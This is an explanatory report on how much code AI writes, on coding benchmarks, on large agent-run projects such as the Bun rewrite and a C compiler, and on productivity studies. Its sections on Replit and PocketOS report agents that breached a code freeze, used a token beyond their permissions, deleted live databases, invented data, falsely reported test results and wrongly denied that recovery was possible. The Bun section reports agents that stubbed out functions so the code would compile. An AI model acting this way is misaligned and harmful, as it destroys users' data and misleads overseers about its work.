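If "contributions" in the prospectus means roughly the same as merged lines, Anthropic passed 90 percent between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the speech in which Amodei predicted it would take at most six. Redwood Research's range of 9 to 15 months was closer, but may also have been slightly too optimistic.

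Amodei's forecast was badly wrong about the date but roughly right about the direction and scale of the change, at least for his own company. Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from a few percent to over 80 percent in about 15 months. A forecast in March 2025 that AI would still be writing a quarter of the company's code a year later would have been much further off than his.

### Measures across the industry

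Nobody has measured the AI share of all new code, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes. The article reports a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, in which 1,149 people estimated that AI had generated "or significantly assisted" 42 percent of the code they committed or contributed in 2025. The figure was 65 percent in Sonar's next survey, according to NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers’ Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds*.

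*AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a lower figure, 47 percent, from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. That figure covers only code that AI generated, while Sonar's also includes code that a person wrote with a lot of AI help, which could explain much of the gap. All these figures are developers' guesses about their own work.

Coding agents opened more than 40 percent of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March, according to GitHub data reported in Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. GitHub is the website where most of the world's programmers store and share code, and a pull request is a proposed change submitted for code review.

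This is the best evidence of how fast agents have spread, but it could misstate the AI share of code. It could be too high because an agent that submits ten one-line fixes counts ten times, while a person who submits one change of 5,000 lines counts once, and because some of the agents' proposals never get merged. It could also be too low, since programmers may let AI write all of a change and then submit it under their own names.

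### How companies count AI-written lines

To calculate the share of its code that AI wrote, a company has to record which lines a model produced, match them with the lines that engineers later merged, and divide by the total. Each step involves a choice. If a model writes a line and an engineer then changes half of it, the company can count the line as AI-written, human-written or partly each. It also has to decide whether to include a script that someone runs once and throws away.

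Anthropic is unusually open about how it counts AI-written code. Its figure of over 80 percent covers only lines merged into production code, whereas its leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more also included scripts and experiments. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated automatically. If Claude wrote 82 of 100 merged lines, an ordinary program generated 10 and people typed 8, Claude's share would be 82 percent of all the lines, but 91 percent of the lines that a person would otherwise have had to write.

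### Why the share does not measure work saved

Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day, then starts using an AI tool that adds another 400. The AI share is now 400 out of 500, or 80 percent, although people write as much code as before. If the team had instead gone from writing 500 lines a day to writing 100, with the tool writing the other 400, the AI share would be the same, but people would be writing only a fifth as much code as before.

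To tell these cases apart, one also has to know how much total output has grown. If people wrote nearly all the code before, then:

code not written by AI, compared with before = growth in output × (1 − AI share)

In the first case, output grew fivefold and people now write 20 percent of it, so they write as much code as they did before. In the second, output did not grow, so people write a fifth as much as before.

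Anthropic has published both numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At an AI share of 80 percent, the code that Claude did not write comes to 1.6 times the 2024 total per engineer. The prospectus puts the increase at more than 45 times for July to September, and at a share of 90 percent the remainder would be 4.5 times the 2024 total. Anthropic's engineers surely don't type 4.5 times as much as they did in 2024, since the company says they now spend their time directing and reviewing. The remainder may be mostly automatically generated files, or Claude's true share may be well above 90 percent. That share would have to be about 98 percent to keep the remainder from exceeding the 2024 total. Either way, the published share doesn't measure how much human work Claude has replaced.

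Extra code is also often worth less than the code people would have written anyway. Redwood Research expects a modest gain in productivity mainly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value, which raises AI's share of code much more than it raises useful output. Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

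One of Anthropic's own examples shows how hard it is to measure the time AI has saved. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic lists the fixes among the work that would not have happened without Claude, so the benefit was a more reliable service rather than four years of saved work.

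Someone also has to check the new code. In a survey of 377 specialists in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 45 percent called code review the main obstacle to releasing software on time, according to Inc. Russia. Thirty-eight percent said review had become slower since the arrival of AI, and 25 percent said it had become faster. Only 26 percent were confident that they understood AI-written code as well as human-written code. JetBrains similarly found that 58 percent of developers spend more time reviewing what AI produces, although 76 percent of regular users said they code faster (IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*). Anthropic has run into the same bottleneck and now has Claude check every proposed change before it is merged.

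Amodei has never claimed that having AI write 90 percent of the code saves 90 percent of the labour. He told Benioff that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Anthropic's total staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026.

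### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with automatic scoring, measure more directly what models can do. The best known for programming is SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023. Its problems are real bug reports from public software projects. The model receives a report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a change that fixes it. The benchmark then runs the project's own tests. The change passes if the tests that detect the bug now succeed and the tests for other features still do.

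The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the problems. Two years later the best models were close to the maximum. These scores are not fully comparable, because most developers switched in 2024 to SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that human programmers had screened for fairness. Even so, the switch could explain only a small part of the rise.

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had organised that screening, published an audit of the benchmark and recommended that developers stop using it. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the bug report never mentions. The auditors also found that leading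 models had seen some of the problems during training.

Bad tests make models look worse than they are, while remembering published repairs makes them look better. About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set, are faulty, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly but never guessed the hidden requirements could score as little as 84 percent. A model that scores well above that may have guessed well or remembered the answers, and the score alone can't show which. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed". SWE-bench is still good evidence that models learned to fix ordinary bugs between 2023 and 2025, but it can no longer be used to rank the best models.

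### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task an agent can handle. Its staff first time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, that take from seconds to many hours. They then have an agent attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a three-hour task and a 33 percent chance of completing a 24-hour one.

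The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. An agent might finish a 16-hour task in one hour, or spend two days on it and fail. Anthropic blurs this distinction when it reports METR's finding that one of its models "could work for 'at least' 16 hours".

By this measure, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes when OpenAI released it in March 2023. GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Anthropic calculates that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. The individual values are less certain than the trend. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

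METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring and put its horizon at "at least" 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails and many that it completes, but it has few long enough for the newest models to fail. If only five tasks in a set took people longer than 16 hours, one lucky success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points and could move the estimated horizon by many hours. METR can fix this only by adding longer tasks, and it must pay skilled people for days of work on each one to establish how long it takes.

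### How often long tasks still need help

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. OpenAI published a figure for real work in September 2026, when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This leaves out failed tasks, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help.

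Anthropic reports a better result for its own staff's work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction in 76 percent of sessions on the most open-ended problems, up from 26 percent six months earlier. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic sorted sessions by how open-ended they were and OpenAI sorted tasks by length. Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether each session had succeeded, so the judge may have the same blind spots as the agent it was judging, as Seymour Cash had the same blind spots as Claudius.

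## Coding agents given a whole project

The tasks that METR and OpenAI measured take a skilled person hours or days. In 2026 two programmers at Anthropic gave agents much larger jobs. Jarred Sumner had them convert Bun, a widely used developer tool, from one programming language to another, and Nicholas Carlini had them write a compiler from scratch. Both projects largely succeeded. On two much smaller jobs, one in 2025 and one in 2026, agents deleted their users' live databases.

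### Why Bun changed languages

Bun runs and tests programs written in JavaScript, the main language of interactive web pages. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in a language called Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so he was also demonstrating his employer's product.

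Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes with memory. A program reserves memory for a piece of data and has to release it exactly once. If it never releases the memory, its memory use can keep growing. If it releases the memory and then uses it again, it may crash. In Zig, programmers have to write the clean-up code everywhere it's needed, and Bun's developers sometimes forgot. Rust, another programming language, does most of the clean-up automatically. Its compiler also rejects many programs that would use memory after releasing it, so developers can fix those mistakes before the program runs.

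Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to convert it by hand, and could not fix bugs or add features during that time. He says Bun would never have done that, so the realistic alternative was to keep repairing the Zig version.

### Dividing and checking the work

Sumner asked for a literal translation, so that anyone who understood the old code could follow the new. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Agents then recorded how long each piece of the program's data had to stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

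The conversion took 11 days and about 50 workflows. Each workflow was a loop that handed out tasks, collected the results and had other agents check them. Typically one agent made a change, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that code which had compiled and looked plausible released memory while another part of the program was still waiting to use it.

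The work went through five stages:

1. Agents translated every file, at up to 1,300 lines a minute. None of the code worked yet.
2. As many as 64 agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
3. Agents got Bun's individual commands to start without crashing.
4. Agents ran Bun's tests and fixed the failures. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.
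5. Once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, Sumner merged the new version.

The tests suited this job unusually well. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. On one version of Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, because an agent can make a test suite pass by skipping the difficult tests.

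When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. When something went wrong, he generally changed the instructions and ran the agents again instead of repairing the code himself.

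### The cost and the mistakes

Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 16 cents for each of the roughly one million lines added. As an Anthropic employee, he didn't have to pay those prices. The figure leaves out his own time, years of work on the tests, and the remaining work. One programmer in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a forum thread among Zig users, objects that a traditional rewrite would by now have produced code written the way Rust programmers write it, which Bun still lacks. In July, about 4 percent of the new code was in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler does not enforce all its memory rules. Sumner expects that share to fall as his team tidies up.

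By July, Bun's developers had fixed 19 features that worked in the Zig version but failed in the Rust one. Most of these failures came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, programmers often add checks that their assumptions hold. The Zig code ran these checks in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent leaves them out of the released version. One check contained a step that Bun needed, so in the Rust version that step ran on the developers' machines but not on customers'.

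In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The AI reviewers and the tests missed both mistakes.

### Bun since the conversion

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner says the tool started 10 percent faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code in July and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, which did not yet have a stable release. Prisma, a database company, had found that Bun's old version stopped answering database queries after a paused server resumed. One of its engineers told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same failures "perfectly".

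Willison reports that the stable release followed on 20 August. Bun's release notes claim more than 2,900 fixes and large reductions in memory use, but these cannot all be credited to Rust, because the developers also changed how Bun manages memory and rewrote much of its networking code. One of Sumner's comparisons is more closely tied to the conversion. After preparing the same small project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. He says his team had tried to fix this memory leak in Zig but had not felt confident enough to merge the result.

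Version 1.4.1 came out on 4 September with 202 fixes, at least 14 of them for faults that version 1.4.0 had introduced, according to *Bun v1.4.1* (2026). One of those faults made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less end too early. The list of fixes does not show which of the faults came from the conversion and which from the many new features. Version 1.4.2 then fixed two faults that Bun traced to 1.4.1, which came out long after the conversion was over. Crash rates per user before and after the conversion would be better evidence than counts of fixes, which also rise when more people report problems.

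### A compiler written by sixteen agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes Carlini's project from February 2026, in which 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the language of most operating systems. The agents had no existing code to translate and no internet access. In two weeks they wrote about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line.

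No agent was in charge. Each picked a task, wrote a small file to claim it, made its changes and combined them with the others' work. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He warns that they must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

Having each agent claim a task worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux operating system, because all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established C compiler, compile most of the Linux files and the new compiler handle the rest. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it failed, the agent gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again. When one file out of 1,000 is at fault, halving the number of possible files each time finds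 it in about ten attempts. Agents could start with different files and so find different bugs.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three families of processor. It also compiled the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. But it had several gaps:

- For one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, it had to call GCC. Its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32.
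- Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- The programs it produced were slower with every optimisation switched on than GCC's were with every optimisation switched off.
- Some projects did not compile at all.

Towards the end, new features and bug fixes often broke code that had worked, and Carlini could not get the agents to overcome this. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation". That is impressive for $20,000, but compilers are a standard university subject, and the model had presumably learned from many textbooks and existing compilers.

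### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit is an American company whose agent builds applications from descriptions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders called SaaStr, spent several days building an application with it and posted his progress online. The main events, according to his posts and the screenshots he published, were these:

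1. Lemkin complained that the agent was inventing data and reporting false test results. It had filled one database with 4,000 fictional people.
2. He declared a freeze. The agent's instructions said to make no more changes without explicit permission.
3. The agent ran a database query that returned nothing. Without asking, it then ran a command that changes the structure of the database, and this erased live records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.
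4. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", had violated his instructions and had destroyed months of work.
5. It also told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

The agent's confession attracted the most attention, but it is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A language model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible explanation, and "I panicked" is what a person might say. The agent's claim about the rollback was wrong, and if Lemkin had believed it, he would have lost data that he could recover in minutes.

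The freeze was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. The agent still had a working connection to the live database, and no software prevented it from running the command. Lemkin later tried to impose another freeze, which the agent broke within seconds.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating the database an agent uses during development from the one customers use. It also announced an easier way to restore a project from backups and a mode for discussing plans with the agent without letting it change anything. Separating the databases matters most, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

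### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written Carlini's compiler two months earlier. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

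The agent had no permission to do that in the files it was working on, so it searched others and found an access token, a kind of password for software. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any operation. The agent sent one command, which according to Crane deleted the production database in nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

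The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. The most recent copy Crane could restore himself was three months old, and customers were arriving at rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Railway recovered the data a couple of days later and changed the command so that deletions no longer take effect immediately.

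PocketOS made mistakes that had nothing to do with AI, such as leaving a powerful token in an ordinary file. A careless employee could have caused the same damage. But an employee who hit a login problem would probably have asked a colleague before searching unrelated files for a password.

### What differed between the projects

| Condition | Bun | C compiler | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
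| Complete tests | More than a million checks | Public test suites and real programs | No reliable tests, and false reports of results | None that covered the deletion |
| Existing program to copy | The Zig version | No code, but GCC's results for comparison | None | Not relevant to the task |
| Ability to undo | Version history, with the old release still available | Version history | Rollback, which the agent said was impossible | Backups deleted with the data |
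| Limits on access | A separate branch that Sumner merged himself | Isolated containers without internet access | A written freeze but full access to live data | A token that allowed any operation |

Good tests and an original to copy improve the quality of the work, while the ability to undo and limits on access determine how much harm a bad step can do. Two minutes into the main translation, one of Sumner's agents ran a command that discards all unsaved changes, and others were hiding and restoring files that were still in use. These commands were as reckless as the ones at Replit and PocketOS, but they could destroy only a few minutes of each other's work. Carlini saw an agent accidentally shut down the loop that kept it running, but the agent was in a disposable container.

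Sumner first dealt with the problem by adding a rule to the instructions and giving groups of agents separate copies of the code. Some of Bun's tests deliberately strain the machine, for example by starting about 10,000 processes. He used the operating system to limit these tests' memory and processor use, because he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'". Even so, the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

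Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially since journalists rarely report cases in which an agent left the database intact. But limits matter even if agents seldom make such mistakes. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and one command in 10,000 is destructive, the chance of at least one destructive command over 50 working days is about 63 percent. Better models reduce that chance, but a read-only connection to the live database prevents data loss there whichever model is used.

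### Why converting is easier than inventing

When agents convert a program, they can answer almost every question about what the new version should do by running the old one. If nobody knows how Bun should treat a damaged file, an agent can give the file to the Zig version and see what it does. Developers can also produce as many new tests as they like by running both versions on the same input and comparing the results. Where the results differ, the new version is usually wrong, and a machine can detect the difference without understanding what the program is for.

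Carlini's agents had no original program to reproduce, but they had close substitutes. After decades of argument, programmers have written down what C programs should do, and GCC could supply a correct result whenever the agents needed one.

A new product has no old version to compare it with. Bun 1.4 also introduced Bun.WebView, a feature for controlling a web browser from a program. A test can show that it opens a page, but not whether developers want browser control inside Bun or would have preferred the team to work on something else. Weber's report for students met its specification but still wasn't what was wanted. Much of Lemkin's project failed in the same way, since he was deciding what he wanted while the agent was building it.

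The success of these conversions is therefore weak evidence that agents can run a software product, but much stronger evidence that they can rewrite existing programs in another language. Companies keep old programs in old languages for decades because rewriting them costs too much. Lattner's review, in Willison's summary, describes manual rewriting and translation as work that is passing to AI. But many of those old programs have few tests, so someone would have to write the tests first.

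### How much a person can read

At their fastest, Sumner's agents produced 78,000 lines an hour. Keeping up would take 195 reviewers, each reading 400 lines an hour, a fairly typical rate for careful work. One reviewer at that rate would need more than a year to read the million lines in the final change. Sumner did not try to read every line. He read a lot of the code beside the original, but mainly he checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences and that the agents were following the guide.

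Reading a sample can establish that a type of mistake is not common. It can't establish that the mistake is absent. If someone reads n randomly chosen lines and finds nothing wrong, a standard approximation gives the highest rate of faults that is still plausible:

highest plausible fault rate ≈ 3 / n (with 95 percent confidence)

If a reader finds no faults in 3,000 lines, the rate could still be one fault per 1,000 lines, or about 1,000 faults in Bun's new code. This estimate also assumes that the reader recognises every fault, and few people would have noticed that a check in Rust disappears from the released version.

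People can still review some things thoroughly even when agents write most of the code. A change to who may delete records, for example, is often only a few lines long. Reviewers can also check whether an agent has weakened or removed tests or added software from an unknown source, and whether the design makes sense. They don't need to read every line to do this, but someone has to separate the few important changes from the thousands of ordinary ones. Carlini, who used to break into companies' software to test its security, worries about programmers releasing code they have "never personally verified".

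### Flaws in AI-written code and AI reviewers

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, regularly gives language models programming tasks that they can complete either safely or with a well-known security flaw. In its spring 2026 results, only about 55 percent of the answers were secure, although nearly all of the code was free of basic errors. Veracode chose tasks where a flaw was likely, so the results don't show how much AI-written code is insecure overall. It also did not give the same tasks to human programmers. But the share of secure answers had hardly changed in a year in which models became much better at writing code that works.

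*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) ran automatic checking tools on about 304,000 changes that five AI coding assistants made to real projects on GitHub. For every assistant, more than 15 percent of the changes introduced at least one problem, and about a quarter of the problems were still there in the latest version of the code. Almost nine in ten of the problems were matters of style and maintainability rather than bugs or security flaws. The tools can't detect code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing.

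Project maintainers may also reject changes that pass the tests. In March 2026 METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to the software in SWE-bench. METR estimated that they would reject about half of those that passed the automated tests. The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, and METR adjusted the estimate for this. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

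Developers can use AI reviewers to check more code. When Anthropic began selling its own review tool in March 2026, it reported that its engineers had marked less than 1 percent of the tool's findings as incorrect. That figure indicates few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many problems the tool missed. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) tested for missed problems by giving eight leading models 350 proposed changes that people had already reviewed. The models found between 15 and 31 percent of the problems the human reviewers had raised, and they did worse when they also received more of the surrounding code. The test doesn't count real problems that the human reviewers overlooked, so it understates what the models contribute. The two results suggest that developers should read an AI reviewer's warnings but should not assume that code is sound because the reviewer found no problems.

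Sumner's reviewers could also share the writer's blind spots, as Seymour Cash shared Claudius's, because they ran on the same model. Withholding the writer's reasoning made them less likely to accept its justifications but did not remove this risk. Bun has since added a check that does not depend on a model's judgement. To find crashes, software continuously feeds altered and random input to the parts of Bun that read files. Claude proposes a repair for each crash, and a person reviews it. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed repairs, few enough for Bun's developers to read them all.

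## What cheaper code has done to software output and jobs

Sumner's conversion of Bun is a poor guide to ordinary programming, since few tasks come with an original to copy and so many automatic checks. Even where AI makes programmers faster, they may not finish much more software, and customers may not want enough of it to keep all programmers employed.

### Trials of individual speed

In 2023 Sida Peng of Microsoft and three colleagues published an early experiment with GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as a programmer typed. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and gave about half of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56 percent less time than the others, who took 161. But the task was small and self-contained, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?*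 (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller reduction among 96 Google engineers given a more complex task. The best estimate was 21 percent, with a wide margin of error.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

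Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the tools they used, mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date. Their misjudgement may matter more now than the slowdown, because many claims about time saved by AI come from asking developers. Most of the regular users in JetBrains' survey said they code faster with AI. They may be right, but METR's developers also thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

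METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

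Both later intervals are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks the estimates are probably too low because people avoided working without AI in the trial. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

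A few tasks like that can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand and 5 percent less with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 19.2 hours with AI, a saving of 66 percent. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures a saving of 5 percent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. The first trial probably had a milder version of the selection problem. A participant described in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

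METR concluded that developers were probably getting more benefit from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of about 20 percent after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

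In a later survey, METR (2026) asked developers separately how much faster they worked and how much more value they produced. The two can differ a lot if AI mainly speeds up work that a developer would otherwise have skipped. METR warns that people answer such questions inaccurately, as its first trial showed.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a business software company set its engineers a public target. With the help of AI, they were to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and they had a year to do it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at the company, which they do not name, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the last month, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025:

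| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in a typical (median) pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI may not have caused all of this, because other things changed at the company during those months. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how colleagues' output changed over the same months. They estimated a gain of 46 percent at the level of use reached by April 2026. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then rose further as the developer used it more.

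The estimated effect depends heavily on the method. When the researchers compared new users only with developers who had not yet started, the average gain was 14 percent by one calculation and 18 percent by another, and chance could explain either. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. But developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so some may have used AI heavily because they had a lot to do.

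People don't seem to have split one change into several to reach the public target, since the typical pull request nearly doubled in size. The number of pull requests that added features grew slightly faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the researchers sorted the changes by their titles, which AI often writes, and they had no measure of whether customers wanted the new features.

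Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing and letting people approve more changes without comment.

The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, although the number of reversals per developer rose by about 40 percent. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that went unmerged rose from 9 to 15 percent. People were also looking less closely, and neither measure would detect a fault that nobody had noticed.

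The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It didn't limit what developers could spend on the tools, and spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. AI raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which the developers also worked on mature projects.

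### From written code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed work beyond the merged change, towards a product that someone uses. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

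| What the developers produced | Level after adopting all three (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Earlier tools also increased the amount of code much more than the number of releases. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent, and agents that work alongside a developer raised lines by 741 percent and releases by 20 percent.

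The researchers could not assign tools at random, so they matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, before so many people were using AI privately. This avoids comparing AI users with other AI users, but anything else that changed on GitHub that year could affect the result. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To allow for this, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

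They then looked at four places where people get software: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

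### Why releases grew less than code

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks at the stages that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code that arrives at a stage and the human work done there. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero means it can't at all. At 0.25, extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

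A simplified version with a single stage, in which both inputs matter equally, shows how strong the limit is:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the estimate, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If the amount of human work stays at 1, then:

| Amount of code (before = 1) | Output (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1.24 |
| 17.3 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 |

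Almost all the gain comes from the first doubling. After that, only more human work, or AI that can do the human's part, raises output much. Amdahl's formula has the same kind of ceiling. Evidence from He and colleagues also fits this explanation, because AI-written changes at that company took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging.

But growth in code can also exaggerate the growth in useful work, because agents tend to write long programs and may save their changes more often than people do. If so, there is less of a gap for bottlenecks to explain. This exaggeration probably accounts for much of the 17-fold rise in lines of code. It explains the rise in pull requests less well, because pull requests at He's company became larger as well as more numerous.

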